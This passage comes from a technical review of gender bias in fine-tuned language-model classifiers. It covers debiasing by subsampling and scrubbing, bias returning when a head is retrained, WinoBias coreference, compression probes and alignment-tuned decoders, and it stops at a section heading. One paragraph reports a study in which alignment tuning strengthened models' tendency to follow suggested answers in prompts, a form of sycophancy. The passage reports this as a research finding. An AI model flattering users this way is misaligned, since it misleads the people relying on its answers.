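With the untuned encoder, balancing the data by subsampling reduces the correlation from 0.839 to 0.158 (0.15 in the paper's main text). The standard deviation over five seeds is 0.156, so the remaining correlation is hard to tell from zero. Accuracy goes up slightly, partly because the test set is balanced too. Every head in this column uses vectors from the same encoder, so the improvement can only come from the head's training data.

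The sum of absolute gaps falls from 3.09 to 1.62, or from about 11 percentage points per occupation to about 6. Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling noise, since even a fair classifier would show gaps in occupations with few examples, and a quarter of the data contains only about 350 rappers.

The last column tests whether fine-tuning on better data improved the encoder. For the subsampled model, the correlation rises from 0.319 to 0.704 when a new head is trained on the original data, which undoes about 87% of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Measured by the sum of absolute gaps, retraining undoes about 71% of the improvement (the sum rises from 1.60 to 2.16, compared with 2.39 for ordinary fine-tuning). Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because the classifier's output looked fairer while the encoder still contained the information a new head needed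 to reproduce the bias.

Scrubbing reduced bias modestly, but the reduction lasted after retraining, whereas most of subsampling's larger reduction did not. With scrubbing, the correlation was 0.704 before retraining and 0.714 after, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the encoder absorbed the debiasing. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because scrubbing had lowered it only from 0.763 to 0.704, so there was little bias to restore. The summed gaps are better evidence. Scrubbing lowered the sum from 2.39 to 2.02, and it was still 1.99 after retraining.

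Oversampling worked far better with the frozen encoder (0.443) than with full fine-tuning (0.729). A model that can change all its weights can probably memorise the repeated biographies, after which training on them no longer reduces its use of gender. Orgad and colleagues similarly suspect that repeated examples lead the model to learn correlations with gender.

### An example in which the encoder never changes

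A model with two features can reproduce both the drop in bias and its return. Suppose a head has to tell surgeons ($y = 1$) from nurses ($y = -1$), with equally many of each. A frozen encoder turns each biography into a vector $(q, g)$, where $q$ is the evidence about the job (1 for surgery, −1 for nursing) and $g$ is the person's gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman).

We assume that in the training data, $q$ agrees with the label 80% of the time and $g$ agrees 85% of the time. The 85% is close to the actual share of men among surgeons in Bias in Bios. We also assume that $q$ and $g$ are independent given the label, so job evidence is equally reliable for male and female surgeons.

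The head computes $s = w_q q + w_g g$, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average of $(y - s)^2$. (The constant is zero because $y$, $q$ and $g$ all average zero.) The solution depends on three averages:

$$E[qy] = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 = a, \qquad E[gy] = 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7 = b, \qquad E[qg] = ab = 0.42.$$

The last one follows from independence. Given the label, $q$ averages $ay$ and $g$ averages $by$, so their product averages $aby^2 = ab$.

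Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives

$$w_q + ab\,w_g = a, \qquad ab\,w_q + w_g = b.$$

Multiplying the left equation by $ab$ and subtracting it from the right one eliminates $w_q$:

$$w_g = \frac{b(1-a^2)}{1-a^2b^2} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.64}{0.8236} \approx 0.54.$$

By symmetry, $w_q = a(1-b^2)/(1-a^2b^2) \approx 0.37$. A man and a woman with the same job evidence differ by 2 in $g$, so their scores differ by about 1.09.

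If the head predicts "surgeon" whenever the score is positive, this gap determines every prediction. A woman with surgical evidence scores 0.37 − 0.54 = −0.17, so the head predicts "nurse". A man with nursing evidence scores 0.17, so it predicts "surgeon". The head therefore classifies all male surgeons correctly but no female surgeons. Its accuracy is 85% on data like its training data, but 50% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

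With balanced training data, $g$ no longer predicts the label, so $b = 0$, the weight on gender is 0, and the head correctly identifies 80% of surgeons of either gender. Even with the original imbalance, the weight is 0 if the job evidence is perfect ($a = 1$), because gender improves the prediction only when that evidence is imperfect.

So a biased result can come entirely from the labels used to train the head. This encoder records gender and job evidence side by side, without linking men to surgery. A fair result also doesn't show that the encoder lacks gender information. The balanced head ignores $g$, but $g$ is still in the vector, and retraining the head on the original data brings the weight on $g$ back to 0.54.

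The example also shows why the encoder matters when the head is retrained. Suppose the head can recover gender correctly only with probability $r$, with random errors. Let $c = 2r - 1$. Replacing $b$ by $bc$ in the formula gives the new weight $w_g$, and the average gap between men and women with the same job evidence becomes $2c\,w_g$. After fine-tuning, Orgad and colleagues' gender probe was right 90.7% of the time without scrubbing and 68.8% with it. With these values of $r$, the gaps in the example are about 0.67 and 0.13. The gap is much smaller with scrubbing because gender is harder to recover, even though the labels are equally unbalanced in both cases.

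With real biographies and the untuned encoder, balancing raised test accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 30 in the example, so real job evidence must be much more than 80% reliable. The independence assumption may also fail. If female surgeons' biographies gave weaker evidence of surgery, a gap could remain after balancing. That gap might come from pretraining or from how people write about female surgeons, and balancing the head's data would not show which. The small correlation left after subsampling suggests that such differences in evidence account for little of the pattern in Bias in Bios.

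Whether the improvement is "superficial" depends on how people use the encoder. If a company deploys the balanced head unchanged, the improvement is real and applicants benefit from it. If someone downloads the encoder and trains a new head on unbalanced data, most of the improvement disappears. The bias that returns comes partly from the new labels, not only from the encoder. It reaches 0.704, compared with 0.839 for a never-tuned RoBERTa with a head trained on the original data, so the tuned encoder is still somewhat better than the starting point.

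### Pronouns and occupations in WinoBias

The other task is coreference, working out which words refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao et al., 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", the pronoun refers to the physician. The sentence is pro-stereotypical because most physicians were men in the US labour statistics the paper used. Changing "he" to "she" makes it anti-stereotypical, but the pronoun still refers to the physician.

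The test has two types of sentence, which are difficult in different ways. Sentences like the one above require knowledge of the world, because the grammar allows either answer. Others, such as "The physician called the secretary and thanked her for the report", can be solved from grammar. A system passes if it is equally accurate on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. Zhao and colleagues note that passing doesn't prove that a system is free of bias.

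Their neural system had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false links, out of 100) of 76.0 on pro-stereotypical sentences that need world knowledge and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. This gap of 26.6 points shrank to 13.5 where grammar also helped. When they swapped the genders in ordinary text, the score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. This fits the two-number example, in which gender matters less when the other evidence is good.

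In the OntoNotes training data, over 80% of the entities with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with neutral codes (anonymisation), added a copy of the data with the genders swapped (counterfactual augmentation), and used debiased word vectors. Together, these changes reduced the neural system's gaps to 1.1 and 2.1 points.

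Orgad and colleagues tested the two data treatments separately on a coreference system built on RoBERTa. The system's head is larger than a linear layer because it has to find candidate phrases and score pairs of them. The table shows the F1 gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, with both sentence types combined.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | After retraining the head on original data | Compression |
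|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.63 | 6.07 | 1.98 |
| Anonymised | 7.26 | 7.42 | 2.07 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 2.30 | 3.67 | 1.50 |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.86 | 1.54 |

Adding gender-swapped copies cut the gap by about two thirds, and much of that improvement remained after retraining. The combined treatment's gap was 4.2 points smaller than the untreated model's before retraining and 3.2 points smaller after. The treatments did not reduce accuracy. On ordinary OntoNotes text, the F1 score was 76.4 for the original model and 77.2 for the combined treatment. Anonymisation alone did not help, and after retraining it left the largest gap of the four models.

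These results contrast sharply with those for subsampled biographies, even though both methods balance gender in the training data. This may be because a gender-swapped copy keeps everything else in a text the same, which directly trains the encoder to treat "he" and "she" alike. Subsampling only removes biographies, and those that remain still differ between men and women in many ways. The tasks and heads also differ, so this comparison can't establish whether this explanation is correct.

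### Does compression predict the bias that returns?

Orgad and colleagues propose compression as a warning sign for superficial debiasing. Compression is higher when a probe needs fewer bits to learn gender from the vectors. For the fine-tuned occupation models, compression was 8.52 after oversampling, 4.12 with the original data, 3.57 after subsampling and 1.70 after scrubbing. After the heads were retrained, the summed true positive rate gaps followed the same order, at 2.59, 2.48, 2.16 and 1.99.

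$R^2$, calculated over all models and seeds, is the share of the variation in a bias measure that a linear fit on compression explains. False positives here are people the classifier wrongly assigns to an occupation. Sufficiency compares the actual occupations of men and women who received the same prediction.

| Bias measure | Occupation, before retraining | Occupation, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
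|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true positive gaps with share of women | 0.046 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.006 |
| Sum of true positive gaps | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.817 | 0.752 |
| Sum of false positive gaps | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.773 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| F1 gap on WinoBias | – | – | 0.821 | 0.709 |

In occupation prediction, compression barely predicts how a classifier treats men and women before its head is retrained. After retraining, it is a better predictor on every measure except false positives, probably because the original heads had learned from different data, which affected their output independently of the encoder. Retraining gives all the heads the same data, so the remaining differences come mostly from the encoders. The pattern was weaker in DeBERTa, a related model, where $R^2$ for the summed true positive gaps rose from 0.000 to 0.200.

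An adapted version of the Word Embedding Association Test explained almost none of the variation among the occupation models, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.079. Compression is therefore the better of these two measures, though it may not be a good one.

The high coreference values are less impressive than they look, because the models form two clusters and a straight line will fit two clusters well whatever causes the difference between them. Models trained with gender-swapped copies have compression near 1.5 and small gaps, while the others have compression near 2 and large gaps. Testing whether compression can rank models more finely would require many more ways of training them.

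The two tasks also use different probes. The biography probe predicts the person's gender, which an encoder might represent without any stereotype. The coreference probe predicts the stereotypical gender of unseen occupations from sentences with masked pronouns. This is much closer to the association that WinoBias tests, which may be why the coreference probe tracks the results better.

Some of the bias measures are also fragile. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the share of women in the biographies with the share in US labour statistics, compression no longer explained the true positive correlation at all. They conclude that such correlations are less reliable than sums of gaps. This caution applies to the correlations of 0.70 and 0.71 in their retraining experiment. The paper's main table and appendix also give different values for sufficiency after retraining (1.32 and 8.37 respectively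 for subsampling). The appendix value is more plausible because it is close to the 9.70 for the untreated model.

### Later tests

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, asked whether classifiers treat groups more equally when an attribute such as gender is harder to recover from their internal representations. They froze BERT and trained a small network on its biography vectors, using one of eight methods. They then trained an attacker to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. They summarised the gender gaps in true positive rate as a root mean square over the occupations.

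With ordinary training, the attacker's accuracy was 98.0% and the gap was 14.9 points. One method designed to hide gender reduced the attacker's accuracy to 76.3%, but the gap rose to 15.7 points. A different method gave the classifier the person's gender and balanced the training. The attacker's accuracy rose to 100%, but the gap fell to 9.6 points and occupation accuracy was 83.7%, the highest of all the methods.

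Overall, the correlation between hiding gender and treating men and women equally was −0.222 for biographies. It was 0.072 for the equivalent comparison in a tweet sentiment task, where the attribute was the author's ethnicity, inferred from the use of African American or Standard American English. These are rough estimates from only eight methods. Still, the classifier from which everyone's gender could be extracted had a smaller gap, which is enough to refute the idea that extractable gender must lead to biased predictions.

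This result contradicts Orgad and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Shen and colleagues didn't retrain their classifiers on biased data, and Orgad and colleagues also found almost no relationship before retraining. Together, the two papers suggest that extractability is a poor guide to how a particular classifier treats people and a somewhat better guide to what could happen if someone replaces its head.

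Work on images and toxic comments supports the view that the head's training data matter a lot. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining only the last layer often improves accuracy for the worst-served group. Their experiments pointed to group balance rather than the geometry of the vectors or the behavior of gradient descent, where they had expected to find the explanation. Retraining helped a lot when the new data were better balanced than the old, but didn't help when the balance was the same. One of their tests used BERT to detect toxic comments, so the result isn't limited to images. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that reweighting the data and tuning only the last layer is enough to make image classifiers fairer.

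But a new head can't recover job evidence that the encoder has lost. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) analyse a model with one feature that determines the label and another that only accompanies it in the training data. As in the surgeon example, the best weight on the accompanying feature is zero when the real evidence is free of noise, and it grows as that evidence gets noisier. They prove that if the real evidence is noisier than the accompanying feature, an encoder trained on such data represents the real evidence weakly. Retraining the head on unbiased data then leaves a much larger error than necessary. The surgeon example meets this condition, since job evidence is right 80% of the time and gender 85%. An encoder that was never tuned on the biased data avoids the problem, which is a reason to freeze it before training rather than after.

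Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no encoder can guarantee this for every possible head and population, unless it forces each head to give everyone the same answer. *SWiFT* (2025) accordingly treats both parts of a model. It first reduces bias in the encoder, then freezes the encoder and resets and retrains the head.

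Keeping the old head also has risks, because the measured gap then partly reflects a mismatch between the altered vectors and a head trained on the originals. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the gender-altering method that left the largest true positive rate gap on DeepSeek's vectors (0.178, against 0.110 for the best method) also had the lowest profession accuracy. The same pattern held for BERT's vectors.

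Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found earlier evidence that some debiasing survives even when the encoder keeps training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on new examples without the penalty. On template sentences, their measure of unequal false alarms across groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model trained without the penalty in both stages. Applying the penalty directly in the final training reduced it to 4.8.

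Jin and colleagues expected freezing the debiased encoder to preserve more of the benefit. It did in one transfer between hate speech datasets, where the measure was 7.8 with a frozen encoder and 12.2 with full fine-tuning. When the transfer was reversed, freezing raised the measure from 6.9 to 8.2. In a third test, on toxic language, the frozen version classified 64.8% of presumably harmless tweets in African American English as non-toxic, compared with 81.2% after full fine-tuning. Freezing also made the classifiers worse at their tasks in all three cases. Jin and colleagues suggest that the head gets less useful evidence from a frozen encoder, so it relies more on simple cues such as group words and dialect.

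## Gender information in encoders before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a whole model changes the vectors that a later probe reads, even if the task has nothing to do with gender. Whether gender information becomes easier or harder to extract seems to depend on the task. After researchers fine-tuned encoders to predict occupations, the gender of the person in a biography became harder to extract. After they fine-tuned one to resolve pronouns, the stereotypical gender of occupations became easier to extract. Neither result shows whether the model became more or less biased.

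### Gradients through an untrained head

Fine-tuning usually starts with a trained encoder and a random head, and the gradient has to pass through that head to reach the encoder. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, work out the consequences for a linear model. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into the vector $Bx$, and the head has weights $v$. For one example with correct answer $y$, the gradient of the squared error is

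$$\nabla_B\,(v \cdot Bx - y)^2 = 2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

Because of the factor $v$, the encoder's vectors move along the head's weights, which are arbitrary at the start. Because of the factor $x^\top$, training changes only how the encoder maps directions that occur in the training inputs. If no training input has a component along some direction $u$, then $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value.

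For example, suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder already computes this sum as $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies $h$ by $v$, so the ideal head has $v = 1$. The only training example is $(1, 0)$, with the answer 1.

With a frozen encoder, training moves $v$ to 1, and the model's output is also correct for $(0, 1)$, which is not in the training data. With fine-tuning from $v = 0$, both $v$ and $b_1$ grow until $v b_1 = 1$. If the training steps are small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1, because both squares change at the same rate. Training therefore ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model now fits the training example perfectly, but $b_2$ is still 1, so its output for $(0, 1)$ is 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ had started at 1, the error would have been zero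 and fine-tuning would not have changed any parameters.

This suggests a two-stage remedy of training the head on the frozen encoder first and then fine-tuning everything. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on image classifiers. They trained on six datasets and tested on new images of the same kind and on ten sets of a different kind, such as satellite images of Africa and Europe after training on images of North America.

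| Training | Same kind of images | Different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping fine-tuning early didn't close the gap with head-only training. Even when the stopping point was chosen using the unfamiliar test images, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training. The advantage of head-only training disappeared with a weaker pretrained encoder or when the test images closely resembled the training images.

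They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the vectors on one animal dataset. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, but about 0.001 for both when the head had been trained first. The head's starting weights therefore strongly affected how much the encoder changed. The vectors of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but only slightly, so fine-tuning a real network also changes the vectors of inputs unlike the training data.

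All these experiments use images, and the remedy only partly carries over to language. When Yang and colleagues trained the head of RoBERTa-large before fine-tuning the whole model, the final vectors still moved a distance of 36.7, compared with 42.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. The average score on nine language tasks was about the same (86.74 against 86.96). Yang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of a model trained to fill in missing words contain too little of what a classifier needs, so the encoder has to change a lot even with a good head. They tested on data of the same kind as the training data, where the image experiments had also shown little benefit.

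A gender probe on a fine-tuned encoder therefore uses vectors shaped by pretraining, the task labels and the head's starting weights. The theory doesn't predict whether fine-tuning makes gender easier or harder to detect. Biographies contain many gendered words, so training on occupation labels can change the directions that encode gender.

### Gender compression layer by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured gender information in BERT base and large, RoBERTa base and JINA, an encoder for document search. They trained a probe at every layer to predict the gender of the person in a Bias in Bios biography. They report compression, which is higher when the probe needs fewer bits to learn the labels, and compare each layer with the same layer of a network with random weights.

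In all the models, compression fell through much of the network to a low point near the end, where the random network scored notably higher. Compression then rose to its maximum in the final layer. The pattern in the early layers is less clear, because the paper reports high compression from the first layer in BERT large and none there in BERT base, but elsewhere says that the lower layers in general contain little gender information.

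They define bias as a margin over the random network, so the final layers count as biased but the low point just before them does not.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret the dip as the encoder suppressing gender and later reconstructing it. But each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer before. If gender is easy to read in the last layer, it must have been present earlier, either in a form that the probe couldn't easily use or in the vectors of other tokens. Low compression therefore doesn't show that an encoder has lost the information, and neither does the fall after fine-tuning.

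They also tested four ways of debiasing encoders. The most effective was counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model on text with the gendered words changed. The table shows its effect on the final layer of BERT large. It also gives scores on two benchmarks of the model's word predictions, where 100 is ideal.

| BERT large | Gender compression | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|
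| Original | 23.08 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Counterfactual data from the start of training | 11.98 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| Counterfactual data added afterwards | 20.34 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

The two debiased models score almost equally well on the benchmarks, but gender is much easier to extract from the one trained on the counterfactual data afterwards. A model's word predictions can become more neutral without much change in how much gender information a probe can extract.

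The drop from 23.08 to 11.98 is smaller than it looks, and gender is still very easy to extract. With two labels, a code that guesses uniformly uses one bit per label, so the probe uses an average of $1/C$ bits per label. This average rose from 0.043 to 0.083 bits, as if the probability given to the correct gender fell from 0.97 to 0.94. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, because the model trained with counterfactual data from the start comes from a separate pretraining run. The MultiBERTs study of 25 copies of BERT showed that such runs can differ widely in bias even with the same recipe.

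Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that debiasing has to happen during training and that larger models store more gender information. The evidence for the first claim is reasonable, though it comes mostly from one model. The second is doubtful, since the final layer of BERT base had a compression of 23.47, slightly above that of BERT large.

### After fine-tuning on occupations

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then fine-tuned BERT base, BERT large and RoBERTa base to predict the 28 occupations from the biographies, with five passes through the data, and probed every layer again. Gender compression fell substantially in all three, especially in the final layers, where it had been highest. In many cases it fell below the random baseline.

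The baseline in this experiment was no longer untrained, because the randomly initialised networks had also been fine-tuned on occupations. A score below this baseline means that gender is harder to extract from a pretrained and fine-tuned encoder than from one that has learned only the occupation task. Orgad and colleagues used an untrained RoBERTa as the baseline and got a similar result. Compression was 10.12 for the pretrained encoder, 5.61 for the untrained one and 4.12 after fine-tuning on occupations. The fine-tuned figure is an average over ten random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.24, so some individual models may well have scored above the untrained encoder.

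Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning may actively suppress gender in favour of information that helps with the task. But compression could also fall without any gender information being removed. Training a classifier spreads the vectors apart by occupation. If the differences between occupations grow while the difference between men and women stays the same size, a probe needs more examples to find the gender difference, and compression falls. Measuring the size of the gender difference before and after fine-tuning, as well as compression, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

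In either case, the fall shows a problem with defining bias as a margin over a random encoder. By that definition, the average fine-tuned RoBERTa in Orgad and colleagues' study has no gender bias, since its 4.12 is below the random encoder's 5.61. Yet the classifiers built on it were better at recognising women in occupations where women are common, with a correlation of 0.763.

### Whether the remaining bias is in the head

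If a classifier is still biased when its encoder contains so little accessible gender information, the bias may come from the head. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that this may be true of much of the bias in fine-tuned models, and that debiasing should focus more on the head. But they inferred the head's role from the fall in compression, and measured only how easily a probe could learn gender from each layer. They did not retrain or examine a head, and they do not report gaps between men and women in the classifiers' predictions.

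The inference fails if fine-tuning has made the encoder's evidence about occupation depend on gender. Suppose the encoder gives each biography a single score for "surgeon", and the head only checks whether it is positive. Among actual surgeons, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.25 for men and 0.75 for women. The classifier recognises 89% of the men and 77% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the best possible gender probe on these scores is right only 60% of the time, and its compression would be barely above 1. So a gap of 12 points can come entirely from the encoder even though a probe can extract very little information about gender from it.

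A direct test would be to freeze an encoder fine-tuned on the original biographies and train a new head on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. If the gaps mostly disappeared, the old head would have been responsible for them. If they remained, the cause would more likely be in the encoder, or in how people write about men and women in the same job. Orgad and colleagues came close to this test, but they trained heads on balanced data only with the untuned RoBERTa, and they always used the original data when they retrained heads on fine-tuned encoders.

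The gaps would probably shrink a good deal, because the balanced head removed most of the stereotypical pattern with the untuned encoder, and Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on better-balanced data helps the worst-served group. But there is also evidence that the encoder contributes to the bias. Arzaghi and colleagues reduced gender bias inside large language models with a method called Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning, and this made decisions on later tasks measurably fairer.

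### Reading pronouns

A more basic objection is that high compression on biographies may show only that the probe can detect "he" and "she" in the encoder's representations. Bias in Bios takes its gender labels mainly from the pronouns in the text, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar left those pronouns in, so the biographies usually contained the answer the probe had to recover. An encoder could therefore score above 20 on this test without associating any occupation with either gender.

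Orgad and colleagues could still extract gender after scrubbing the explicit words, though it was much harder. To find the remaining clues, they trained a classifier on the word counts of scrubbed biographies, repeatedly deleting the most useful words and retraining it. Words such as "husband", "children" and "nurse" pointed to women, and "software", "chief" and "sports" to men. Some of these words reveal the occupation, which can be used to guess the gender. But differences remained among nurses alone, where "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" and "forces" to men.

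The objection could also explain the rise in the final layer and the fall after fine-tuning. An encoder trained to fill in missing words often has to predict a pronoun, so its last layer needs to encode gender. Once the encoder is fine-tuned to classify occupations, it no longer has to do this. If that is the main reason for the fall, fine-tuning has made the final vectors less informative about pronouns, and the fall is weak evidence about whether the encoder still associates surgery with men.

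A head can use pronouns it reads from the encoder's output to treat men and women differently. This can do harm, but the pronouns' readability should not be called a bias of the encoder. Probing the encoder for gender on scrubbed biographies before and after fine-tuning, with a word-count classifier for comparison, would show how much of the change in gender information goes beyond pronouns.

The choice of cue matters in newer models too. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) compared two signs of a user's gender in requests for emails and other workplace documents. Wording more common among women, such as "maybe" and "we", led to plainer and less formal responses. The gender of the name at the end of the prompt had no such effect, so a test that used only names would have missed the effect of wording. Yet Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct encoded the two cues in nearly the same places.

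### Why coreference gives the opposite result

The compression results for coreference go in the opposite direction. The table shows Orgad and colleagues' figures for both tasks.

| RoBERTa | Gender of the person in a biography | Stereotypical gender of an occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Pretrained | 10.12 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 4.12 | 1.98 |

The biography probe was given one vector for the whole text, which included the pronouns and the name. The coreference probe was given only the vector of an occupation word it had not seen in training, with the pronouns masked. The coreference test largely avoids the pronoun objection, and on the pretrained encoder its probe did slightly worse than guessing.

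Gender is also more useful for some tasks than others. If a biography describes surgical training in detail, the person's gender adds little to predicting their occupation. In coreference, gender often helps to decide which person "she" refers to, so it is useful for the vector of "the secretary" to encode a likely gender. Fine-tuning on coreference could therefore make the stereotype easier to recover from the encoder, while fine-tuning on occupations could make pronouns harder to recover.

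The rise to 1.98 could come from the fine-tuning data or from pretraining. OntoNotes, the coreference training text, is unlikely to be the source of most of it, because it contains very few examples of each occupation, as Orgad and colleagues note. Compression also rose to 1.50 when they added gender-swapped copies of the text, which should cancel any link between occupation and gender in the training data. Pretraining had probably already taught RoBERTa many of these associations, and fine-tuning put them in a form that a linear probe could use. If so, the frozen encoder's 0.96 was misleading. A stereotype may appear after fine-tuning, even on balanced data, when a probe found nothing beforehand.

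This explanation remains uncertain because the task and the probing data changed together. Probing both fine-tuned encoders on both kinds of text could separate their effects. If training on occupation prediction also made the stereotypical gender of occupations easier to extract, the probing data would explain much of the contrast. If training made it harder to extract, the task would be the better explanation.

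### Tuned decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers usually train them further, in a step called alignment, to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter model directly whether it agreed with racial stereotypes, alignment reduced stereotyped answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative words, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

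They then inserted the 8-billion-parameter models' internal vectors for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or colour. Their score is positive if the inserted vectors favour "color" and negative if they favour "race". Alignment made race harder to read from the ambiguous words, whose score moved from −0.022 to 0.188, but easier to read from first names associated with a race, whose score moved from −0.038 to −0.345.

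Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model is more biased with the ambiguous words because it doesn't represent them as possibly referring to race, so its safety training doesn't take effect. Part of the increase may be unrelated to race, since the aligned model gave nearly the same share of negative matches as with the ambiguous words when the prompt made clear that the words were colours (93.6%), but only 38.5% when the prompt used names. Still, the experiment shows that weaker group information inside a model can go together with more stereotyped answers.

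Tuning can also strengthen an internal signal. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines a non-social bias, the tendency of models to follow hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer. Pretrained models almost never followed these hints and had only weak traces of them in their internal vectors. Alignment tuning made the relevant direction in those vectors three to five times stronger.

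*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) is the closest decoder counterpart to the encoder experiments. It compares changes in a model's internal bias with changes in its biased or toxic output during fine-tuning. The two were related under full fine-tuning, and the relationship was still visible with LoRA. An older association test for sentence vectors was much worse at detecting the changes. These results support using internal measurements to monitor fine-tuning, provided that the measurements can detect the relevant changes.

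None of these studies tracks gender compression through the layers of a decoder before and after fine-tuning. OLMo 3, a fully open family of models, would suit such a test. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, prompted OLMo 3 checkpoints from successive training stages to write stories about people with given occupations. When the prompt stated the person's gender, later training increased the variety of stories about men, but the increase for women was smaller or not significant. Probing the same checkpoints with pronouns masked would show whether their internal gender information changed at the same stages.

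## Fully fine-tuned classifiers: bias from pretraining or from the training data

A fine-tuned classifier can pick up bias from the text its encoder was pretrained on or from the labelled examples it was fine-tuned on. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes from pretraining survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the final task. One version adds that most of that harm comes from the pretrained model. If this is right, removing bias from one popular encoder would improve every classifier built on it. Otherwise, developers have to look for the source of the bias in their own fine-tuning data.

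Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested on two tasks whether bias comes from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data, and concluded that the fine-tuning data matter more. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, concluded nearly the opposite from classifiers of film reviews. Both teams found that simple edits to the fine-tuning data changed little, but they interpreted this result differently.

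### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base, first to predict occupations from Bias in Bios biographies without pronouns. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for women by the rate for men. A ratio below 1 means that the classifier correctly identifies the occupation less often for women than for men.

The second task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", they measured how much more often the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments containing the term than harmless comments in general. (The formula printed in the paper has the labels reversed and would measure missed toxic comments, but the text describes false alarms.)

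They also measured bias in the pretrained model's word predictions. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences like "she is a nurse", correcting for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences like "the gay person is ..." and used a separate sentiment classifier to rate how negative the model's 20 most likely words were.

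Without any intervention, bias before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 across the occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms. The hypothesis predicts such correlations, but they would also arise if the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data contained the same stereotypes.

### Changing the encoder first

To distinguish between these explanations, Steed and colleagues altered the encoder before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its input vectors or replaced all its weights with random ones. They also applied SentDebias, which subtracts gender directions much as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. The table shows how strongly each altered classifier's biases correlate with those of the unaltered one.

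| Change before fine-tuning | Occupations: accuracy | Occupations: correlation | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 94.3% | – |
| Uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.67 | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.90 | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 80.4% | 0.93 | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| SentDebias at 50 times normal strength | – | 0.96 | – | – |

A classifier trained from random weights favours each gender in nearly the same occupations as the pretrained one, so the biographies alone are enough to produce the pattern. SentDebias reduced the bias in the pretrained model's word predictions, but the classifier's chance of recognising a surgeon was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women.

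The toxicity results are less clear. Noise and random weights modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. The classifier without pretraining was also much less accurate, so some of the difference may come from its lower accuracy rather than the absence of pretrained stereotypes.

These results show that pretraining isn't necessary for the bias, but it may still contribute in a normal classifier. If the pretraining text and the biographies both link surgery with men, either could produce the gap without the other.

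### The regression

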